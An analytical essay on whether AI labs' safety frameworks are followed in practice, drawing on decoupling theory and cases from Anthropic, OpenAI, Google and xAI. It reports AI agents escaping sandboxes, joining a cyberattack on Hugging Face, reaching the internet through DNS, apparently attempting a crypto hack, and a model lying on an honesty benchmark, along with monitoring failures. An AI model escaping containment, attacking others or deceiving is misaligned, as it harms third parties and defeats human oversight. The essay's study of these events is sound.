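The scores measure quality against an external standard, so they don't directly measure similarity. Two companies could both score 18% by doing well on different criteria. But SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

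Borrowing from peers would raise Anthropic's score by 20 points and triple the median, so the frameworks can't be copies of one another. The companies had developed different strengths, and even the leader lacked useful practices that a competitor had already written down. Mimetic pressure can't have been very strong if companies left so many useful practices uncopied.

All the companies did too little in the areas that account for the 46 points that would still be missing. SaferAI itself offers the innocent explanation that AI risk management is very young compared with risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Some of the criteria may also suit those industries better than AI. A low score doesn't show that a company copied its framework or wrote it for appearances.

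### Similar risks or a common template?

If labs face the same dangers, their frameworks should be similar even if no lab cares about legitimacy. Several common features fit this explanation well. Eleven of the twelve companies list biological or chemical weapons among the risks they cover, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. Companies also have a practical reason to protect model weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Engineers could have recognized the need to prevent theft without reading a competitor's policy.

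The choice of which dangers to include owes more to convention. The World Internet Conference's report finds that harm from crime, false information and failures in critical systems is already substantial, whereas evidence about catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. Most frameworks nevertheless concentrate on catastrophic risks and contain little about fraud or misinformation. This focus is defensible because a company can correct many ordinary harms after they happen and handle them under other policies. But the companies didn't each have to arrive at it independently, because the Seoul commitments had already called for frameworks about severe risks.

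Cohere's framework is the clearest case of a company adopting the format without addressing the problem it was designed for. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR found no capability thresholds in it. Cohere may have published it to gain legitimacy. A simpler explanation is that Cohere had promised two governments a framework and wrote about the risks its products actually posed.

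Shared omissions are a better test of why the frameworks look alike than shared features are. Companies may independently include the same idea because it is good, but that doesn't explain why all of them leave out something useful. The evidence points to different causes for different omissions.

Some gaps reflect the state of the science. The Future of Life Institute criticized frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive such thresholds from expected harm, by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the probability that each succeeds and the damage from a success. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number. The policies of xAI and Magic do rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but a benchmark score is useful as a threshold only if somebody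 knows how much danger it represents.

Other gaps are in the companies' interest. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Preparing a joint response would cost each company money, while most of the benefit would go to others, so companies would have reason to leave it out even if they had never seen each other's frameworks. Self-interest may also help explain why the Future of Life Institute found a lack of genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority, since having either would limit what executives can do.

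Neither explanation fits the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found as well when they compared five frameworks with international risk-management standards. The companies often didn't define risk, justify their choice of thresholds or explain how a test result relates to the severity and likelihood of harm. The standards already address these basics, and industries such as medical devices have used them for years. Adding a definition of risk requires no scientific breakthrough and costs almost nothing. The five companies included Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which had the resources to consult any standard.

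If these companies had started from the ordinary literature on risk management, at least some of them would probably have filled these gaps. More likely, they started from the few documents and proposals that already existed in AI and reproduced their omissions. These shared gaps are the strongest evidence in the texts for a common template, but they aren't conclusive, because a vague definition of risk also leaves a company more freedom, which every company has a reason to want.

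## Decoupling: how a policy can stand while practice goes its own way

Two companies can publish safety frameworks with the same headings and still test and release their models very differently. Meyer and Rowan wrote in 1977 that organizations in one industry tend to have similar formal structures but "may show much diversity in actual practice". The first four numbered propositions of their paper explain how this happens.

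### From shared beliefs to formal structures

Meyer and Rowan start from what they call rationalized myths, which are widespread beliefs that some structure is the proper technical means to a purpose. People hold these beliefs so firmly that they take the structure's value for granted and don't check the results. Such a belief can still be true. A personnel department may well be useful, but most large companies have one because everybody assumes that a proper company does.

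Meyer and Rowan's Proposition 1 is that when such beliefs arise in an area of work, existing organizations add the matching structures and new organizations form around them. Their Proposition 2 is that modern societies have more of these beliefs, covering more areas of life. In one of their examples, as safety and pollution became public issues, organizations adopted safety rules, safety departments and the professionals to run them.

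According to Proposition 3, organizations that adopt the accepted structures gain legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures improve their work. Investors may trust a company's plans more if economists have analysed them, even if nobody reads, understands or believes the analysis. If the plans fail, managers can point to the analysis to show that they were prudent. A lab's published risk report could likewise win trust and help managers defend their decisions later, even if it were inaccurate.

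Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, tested whether investors reward structures that exist only on paper. They studied long-term incentive plans, which make part of top managers' pay depend on the company's results over several years. Shareholders wanted these plans to align managers' interests with their own. Using data on more than 400 corporations over ten years, Westphal and Zajac found that the stock market reacted favourably when a company adopted a plan, even if the company never put it into effect. Symbolic plans also made companies less likely to adopt other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

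The investors weren't necessarily naive. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) reports that companies never granted any shares under 54 percent of the plans. They did use the other 46 percent, so the announcement of a plan was still mildly good news. The effect on other reforms is more worrying for AI safety, because it suggests that an unused structure can do harm by reducing the pressure to adopt one that works.

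### Why structure and work come apart

Structures that bring legitimacy can get in the way of the work. A bus company has to serve its required routes even when the buses are nearly empty. General rules also fit particular cases badly, as when a mandated curriculum doesn't suit the pupils. And because different parts of society have different expectations, an organization may adopt rules that contradict one another. Evaluators may expect an AI lab to test each model for as long as it takes, while customers and investors expect the lab to release it on schedule.

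Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out of this conflict and find each only a partial solution. An organization can refuse to adopt the expected structure, but it then loses support and may be unable to prove that it works better without the structure. It can follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from everyone who makes other demands, but staff and outsiders will soon lose patience. It can admit that the structure doesn't suit the work, but this destroys the legitimacy the structure was supposed to bring. Or it can promise reform, but this implies that the present structure is illegitimate. This last objection seems weaker for AI labs. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include a process for updating the policy, and in a field this young a revision can look like a sign that the lab is learning.

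According to Proposition 4, managers instead let the work depart from the formal structure, because enforcing the structure closely would expose how poorly it fits the work. They delegate the work to professionals and don't watch it closely. They define goals vaguely, or in terms of activities instead of results, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats and pays little attention to how many it cures. Staff sort out practical problems among themselves, breaking the rules if necessary. The organization can then keep its respectable structure and its freedom to adapt, as long as nobody compares the structure too carefully with the work.

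A decoupled structure can leave daily work almost unchanged. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 1993 study by Brunsson and Olsen, who found that Swedish Rail had formally carried out a radical reorganization. Management expected near chaos, but the trains kept running and the supervisors who ran them kept working almost as before. Decoupling also made the reform easier to agree on, because the operating departments cooperated more willingly when it didn't affect their work.

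Nobody in this account has to be acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence people show in a decoupled organization is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who believe in the organization also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They take no position on whether such organizations serve society worse than tightly controlled ones. (Their last two propositions, on displays of confidence and the avoidance of inspection, explain how the arrangement lasts.)

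Later researchers have often been less charitable. Boxenbaum and Jonsson define decoupling as deliberate and say that organizations that do it must avoid close inspection or be exposed as frauds. Under their definition, a critic of a lab needs evidence of what its executives intended, not just evidence that the policy doesn't govern the work. A definition that doesn't require intent is closer to the original paper and more practical for studying AI labs, whose executives' intentions are rarely on record.

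### What counts as decoupling

*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews 60 articles on decoupling. It describes policy–practice decoupling as occurring when an organization doesn't carry out a formal policy or regularly violates it. Several other things can look like this from outside. Suppose a lab has a rule to test every new model for dangerous capabilities for two weeks before release.

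| What the lab does | What it is |
|---|---|
| Keeps the rule on paper, but routinely gives the testers four days | Policy–practice decoupling |
| Tests for four days and announces that it tested for two weeks | Lying |
| Schedules two weeks, loses five days to a computer failure, records the shortfall and fixes the cause | Failed implementation |
| Announces that the period is now four days, and keeps to that | An openly changed policy |
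| Tests for two weeks, but the findings rarely reach the engineers training the next model | Loose coupling |
| Advertises the two-week rule to win customers, but gives the testers four days | Ethics washing |
| Tests for two weeks with methods that could not detect the danger | Means–ends decoupling |

Decoupling differs from lying in that it doesn't require a false statement. In the first row, the release manager may sincerely regard two weeks as a target, and the testers may think four days is enough. Decoupling and lying can also occur together, since a lab that has stopped following its rule will be tempted to mislead anyone who asks about it.

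A single test cut short could be either decoupling or failed implementation. Whether it keeps happening and how the lab reacts help distinguish the two. If testers lose ten days before every launch, always to meet the launch date, decoupling is the more likely explanation. Anthropic's late round of tests in its first year under its framework looks more like failed implementation, because the delay was three days and the company reported it itself.

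A lab that openly shortens its test period has brought its formal policy back into line with its practice. The public may be less safe as a result, but the right complaint is that the new rule is too weak. Critics can make that complaint without inside knowledge, which they would need to show that the lab had quietly ignored the old rule.

Loose coupling is much broader than decoupling and covers any weak connection between parts of an organization. Boxenbaum and Jonsson warn that some studies of decoupling come close to confusing the two. The lab in the table's fifth row is an example of loose coupling rather than decoupling, because it follows its rule completely, but the rule doesn't specify who should read the results.

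Ethics washing means promoting an image of responsibility for the sake of reputation, so the term implies a motive. If a lab ignored an internal rule that no outsider had heard of, that would be decoupling but not ethics washing. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) note in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* that the gap between an AI company's principles and its practice can also start with employees, when they face uncertainty, poor incentives or badly defined roles.

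### When organizations decouple

Organizations under similar pressure differ in how closely they follow their own policies, so an outsider has reason to investigate what a particular organization does. Researchers have found some conditions that make decoupling more likely.

Decoupling is more likely when an organization adopts a practice late. Westphal and Zajac's *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) found that early adopters of the pay plans were more likely to use them to align managers' interests with shareholders', while later adopters were more likely to be seeking legitimacy. Plans also went unused more often in companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance. Boxenbaum and Jonsson interpret the difference between early and late adopters as a matter of belief, since organizations decouple more often when they don't fully believe that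 a practice works. They also cite Kostova and Roth (2002), who found more decoupling among organizations that distrust whoever is pressuring them.

But late adoption is an indirect sign of doubt. Among the hospitals that Kennedy and Fiss studied, early and late adopters had much the same motives.

The 2001 paper by Westphal and Zajac gives the most detailed evidence on executive power. It concerns share repurchase plans, in which a board authorizes the company to buy back a stated number of its own shares. Buybacks give shareholders cash that executives might prefer to spend on expansion. The 412 large and medium-sized American companies in the study adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Investors were pressing for such policies at the time, and studies had generally found that share prices rose when a company announced one.

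Westphal and Zajac found that companies carried out an average of about 9 percent of each plan per year in the five years after adopting it. They also built an index of the chief executive's power over the board from four facts: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned.

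Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans, but the effect was small. In the main model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power went with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in the share of a plan carried out each year. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unused, or if they had earlier left their own executive pay plans unused. Both tendencies were stronger when the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac infer that executives learn, from their own experience and from their peers, that they can adopt a policy without carrying it out.

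Repurchase plans are an imperfect model for safety rules. They permit purchases but set no date for them, so a company that buys nothing has arguably broken no promise. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt and performance, which makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to financial prudence. A company that writes in its safety framework that it "will" run a test makes a firmer commitment, and ignoring that commitment would be clearer evidence of decoupling.

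The effect of power also depends on what powerful people want. With buybacks, executives had a reason to resist. Jabbouri and colleagues summarize a 2004 study by Fiss and Zajac of 112 German companies that adopted a policy of putting shareholders first. In that study, powerful people who were committed to the policy narrowed the gap between policy and practice.

Outside pressure can also narrow the gap between policy and practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 2005 survey of 302 senior financial executives by Stevens and colleagues, which found that executives were less likely to decouple their company's ethics code from strategic decisions when they felt strong pressure from suppliers, customers or shareholders. That finding depends on the executives being candid about their own conduct. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also report a 2014 study by Marquis and Qian, which found that companies with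 close ties to a government were reluctant to decouple if those ties meant that officials might be monitoring them.

Different parts of one company can follow the same policy to different degrees. *Faking It, or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examined subsidiaries of multinational corporations and, according to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, found that the likelihood of decoupling varied substantially with both the local environment and conditions inside the corporation. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether a whole AI lab follows its framework, since its security team might follow it closely while a product team does not.

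Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers who work with AI and surveyed 303 people in similar roles. They found that uncertainty and a sense that somebody else was responsible made these managers less likely to act on ethical concerns, while committed leaders and clear principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. Most of the interviewees worked in technology, but the study included anyone who used generative AI at work, so it provides little evidence about AI labs in particular.

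### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, unlike the subjects of these studies, concerns physical danger, and it resembles the AI safety frameworks in several ways. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989 after a series of accidents, including one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies Press, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

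*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) explains that the programme required managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the dangers. The programme did not require any particular technology or level of performance. A safety framework likewise commits a lab to assessing its models and planning for danger, but lets the lab choose its own thresholds.

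Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, and each member's chief executive signed the company's annual assessment of its own progress. The association didn't require outside verification. By the time researchers evaluated the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others in the same line of business, adjusting for size.

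Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme made its members worse, but they found no sign that it improved them. Over the same ten years, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Someone looking only at members would have seen pollution falling and might easily have credited the programme.

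King and Lenox suspected that membership was a "smoke screen" that made careless companies hard to tell from careful ones. They acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more accurately in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. They also acknowledge that the programme may have improved things that emissions data don't capture, such as accident rates.

Jabbouri and colleagues list this study among those on policy–practice decoupling, but its data can't show that members ignored the codes. King and Lenox measured pollution and did not observe whether companies carried out the practices. Members may instead have faithfully followed codes that did little to reduce emissions. An outsider who sees a bad result at an AI lab will face the same uncertainty about its cause.

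King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. The institute twice shared its own assessments with the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. However, according to Jabbouri and colleagues, a 2010 study by Short and Toffel of 7,274 American industrial facilities found that real compliance was more likely where legal regulation was strong but the threat of sanctions was lower. Scrutiny may therefore produce some of the effect that King and Lenox attribute to punishment.

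The chemical industry eventually accepted some outside checking. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as responding to the research that it had replaced the old codes with a modernized management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

### Predictions for AI labs

If AI labs behave like the organizations in these studies, companies that published frameworks around the Seoul deadline in February 2025 should depart from their frameworks more often than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published earlier. This prediction is hard to test fairly because some late adopters build less capable models that never come near a dangerous threshold, so they can easily comply with rules that never apply to them.

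Comparing commitments within one lab avoids that problem. Staff will probably follow the rules they believe in more closely than the ones they doubt. Every lab has commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing its model weights, so it will probably follow its security rules more closely than a promise to halt development. But keeping that promise is also far more expensive, so a difference in compliance could reflect cost as much as doubt.

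The findings on executive power suggest looking at who chooses the directors and who can overrule the safety staff. Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of the board, which should make decoupling less likely if the trustees use that power. At OpenAI, company leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so more depends on those leaders' own convictions. A powerful chief executive who cares about a safety rule may enforce it more strictly than any committee would.

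The sharpest prediction comes from weak monitoring. It is that labs will reliably keep commitments outsiders can check, such as publishing a report by a certain date, but will be less reliable about those outsiders can't check, such as giving testers enough time or interpreting the policy strictly. This is hard to test because evidence about the uncheckable commitments will come mainly from leaks, embedded evaluators and the labs' own admissions.

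The theory would be weaker if a lab repeatedly kept an expensive commitment when nobody outside could have detected a breach, or if labs broke easily checked promises as often as ones that are hard to check. It would also be weaker if practice were stricter than policy about as often as it was laxer, since that would suggest ordinary imprecision in how companies write and apply rules.

Inexperience is the main rival explanation for any gaps between policy and practice. Labs are young, and their first attempts at a difficult procedure will often go wrong. If inexperience fully explains the gaps, labs should miss light and burdensome commitments alike, and miss fewer of both as they gain experience. Decoupling would produce gaps that persist from one model to the next and that cluster where following the rule would delay a release.

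## What labs did when a safety commitment was costly

A lab that cares about safety and a lab that only wants to look careful will both follow a safety rule when doing so requires little sacrifice. Their behaviour should differ when the rule would delay a release, use up scarce computing power or let a rival get ahead. Few models have reached the frameworks' thresholds, so such cases are still rare, but several labs had faced one by late 2026.

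### Sixteen companies and the White House

The broadest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers an earlier set of pledges, many of them easy to honour. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models for dangers and protecting model weights to supporting education. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere.

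These figures measure disclosure more than practice. A company earned a point if the researchers found that its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Otherwise it scored zero, whether it had done nothing or had not published what it did. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories also largely don't develop models, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. The scores can also overstate practice, since a company that documents a security programme and then neglects it would still earn the point.

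The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The study scored anything a company kept private as zero, so these members may have kept their promises better, or they may just publish more. The scoring rule also means the study can't test the prediction that labs keep checkable commitments more reliably than uncheckable ones. Nor can the study show whether companies would have done the same things without the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

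Individual episodes provide better evidence because documents and dates make it possible to compare what a rule required with what the lab did next. A lab can follow a burdensome rule, openly revise it or quietly leave it unmet. Sometimes the public record isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in 2025

Anthropic's framework used to sort models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. On May 22, 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied the third level for the first time. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added filters to block dangerous requests about such weapons and tightened the security around the model's weights.

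Anthropic followed its rule and chose the more cautious option when it was uncertain. The safeguards included filters, which use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions from paying customers. However, the rule allowed Anthropic to release the model with safeguards in place, and it released the model and introduced the safeguards on the same day. The episode therefore shows that Anthropic would accept some expense and inconvenience, but not whether it would have given up a release.

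Anthropic had also made the rule easier to follow. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect eight days before the release, excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the third level's security standard. Anthropic published the change, but the timing matters because the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its work three times between July and September 2026. Its Preparedness Framework seems to have caused only one of these halts.

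In July, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July, but OpenAI did not announce it until August 18.

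The framework's instruction to halt development applies to models at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not placed any model there in July. On August 6, after the pause had begun, the company first concluded that Astra might be at that level, and Astra had no part in the attack. In its August post, OpenAI gave the early evidence about Astra as a second reason for slowing down, but in September it tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident alone. OpenAI also wrote in the August post that its new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Management therefore seems to have decided on the pause outside the framework.

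OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an explanation that fits this reading. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A promise that depends on what the company feels leaves the decision to its executives, whom a threshold is supposed to constrain.

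OpenAI said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. But OpenAI would have had strong reasons to pause even without a written framework, because its agents had attacked another company and it could not safely keep running them in an environment they had already escaped.

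The Astra slowdown is the best candidate for a halt that the framework caused. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI announced the risk itself and was not responding to a scandal about Astra.

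It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule exactly. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified standards for its safeguards and security controls. OpenAI halted only part of the work on Astra. Since it had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, it may have done more than the framework required. But if a credible suspicion was enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI should have stopped all development unless the standards already existed.

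There is some reason to doubt that they did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In an August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident and had started to implement them. Some of those requirements may have been ready by August 7, but this is unclear from the posts.

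On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning. The framework affected what the company did, but the company also wrote the standards and decided when it had met them. During the same weeks, OpenAI denied a report, relayed by Constantin, that it had disbanded its Preparedness team.

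The September pause followed another escape. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models. Kahn reports that the company promised not to resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption on October 24.

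OpenAI attributed this pause to a flaw in its network controls and did not cite a capability threshold. Management again seems to have acted before it had a written rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 while the pause was still on, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". One could argue that its existing framework required the pause anyway, because a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development and the escape showed that a safeguard had failed.

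The escape also tested a procedure that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Its monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false and had to pause the run immediately if they could not, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the alert came after 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours. That is about two hours longer than the procedure allowed.

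TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the automatic shutdown had failed. This was a failure of implementation rather than decoupling, especially since OpenAI published a technical report within a week. But the August procedure relied on people as well as software, so the failed shutdown doesn't fully explain why the run continued for so long. The published account may also be incomplete, as Kahn notes that the research organization Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

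In both July and September, OpenAI's practice was stricter than its written framework, which counts against decoupling. But both pauses followed security failures, and the July failure had already hurt an outside company. The pauses show that OpenAI would accept weeks of delay after something had gone wrong. The framework is meant to make a lab stop before something goes wrong, and only the Astra slowdown is evidence of that.

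### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The company's main argument in the new version was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

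Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as writing that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so everyone involved had a reason to hope for a different finding. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

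Meyer and Rowan argue that a similar pressure leads staff to apply ill-fitting rules loosely. In a safety framework, staff can do this most easily when deciding what a test result means. Karnofsky's account is unusual evidence because he wanted the policy to work.

Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, replies that the old requirements were not wrong but failed because they applied only to Anthropic. She argues for imposing substantive standards on every company. She notes that critics predicted in 2024 that labs would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also argues that if the most safety-conscious company treats binding law as something to minimize, the rest of the industry will follow.

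Anthropic and Gallagher agree that competition makes a unilateral promise to pause very hard to keep, but they disagree about whether the promise was still worth having. A promise that a company will probably break can mislead the public, but it also gives critics a standard to hold the company to and makes a similar law easier to propose.

Six months later, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks on its own, held back its largest run for longer and still released Astra in early September. It could evidently withstand a short unilateral pause, though a pause of several months would be a much harder test. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not join in. Axios reported in August that Anthropic thought it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic's own conduct therefore supports its claim that competitors carry on when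 one lab stops.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not become careless after dropping the promise. In June 2026 it released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". That month it also called for a global pause in AI development. The call was consistent with its stated objection to pausing alone, but it required little sacrifice from the company because no global pause was imminent.

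### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

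The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a certain attack, refusing to give them mostly inconveniences OpenAI's own customers. The conditions are meant to stop OpenAI from using this argument to justify every relaxation of its safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the new framework from the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The clause could lead to a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else. The last condition gives limited protection against this, because it is easy to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is the strongest of the four conditions, since outsiders could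 at least see that OpenAI had used the clause.

OpenAI adopted the clause in an open revision, long before any model reached the Critical level. It did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra, even though delaying the model was costly. This is mild evidence that OpenAI did not treat the clause as a general way out of its commitments, but it may also be that no rival had released a model that met the clause's conditions.

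The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers the framework covers. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings, told Fortune that the change ignored context and called the framework "another example of the technology sector's hubris". Again, the company published the change and gave a reason, so critics could object.

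### Rules that labs may have broken

Gallagher describes several cases in which a lab kept its rule but apparently did not follow it. In the first, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, large-scale internal use of such a model requires safeguards against misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

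In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

The framework's text mostly supports the critics. In its table, the column of required safeguards makes no exception for models that lack long-range autonomy. The column explaining the risk does mention such autonomy, so OpenAI's reading isn't baseless. But if the rule depends on an ability OpenAI cannot measure, it can hardly be confident that the rule doesn't apply. On the more natural reading, OpenAI left a commitment unmet, though it did disclose the problem deep in its report.

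Google may have been late to evaluate an update to Gemini 3. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety evaluations before the launch.

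A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days. This is plausible, but Google may still have tested the model on time and only published the results late. Outsiders also can't tell whether the tests Google mentioned were the ones its framework required.

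Elon Musk's company xAI more clearly missed a commitment. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, by Gallagher's count six months after the deadline the company had accepted at Seoul. xAI had little excuse, because finishing a document on time is much easier than delaying a model.

In its August framework, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

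The rule may have been poorly designed, because a benchmark for honesty in conversation may have little relevance to a coding tool. But xAI had just written the rule and could have exempted coding tools. This is the clearest case of a lab releasing a model that its written limit would have blocked.

### Sorting the episodes

| Episode | What the written rule required | What happened to the rule |
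|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards if it could not rule out a dangerous capability | Followed, just after an open revision |
| OpenAI, competitor clause, April 2025 | No adjustment for rivals' conduct in this form | Openly revised |
| xAI, safety framework, 2025 | Publication by February 2025 | Quietly unmet until August |
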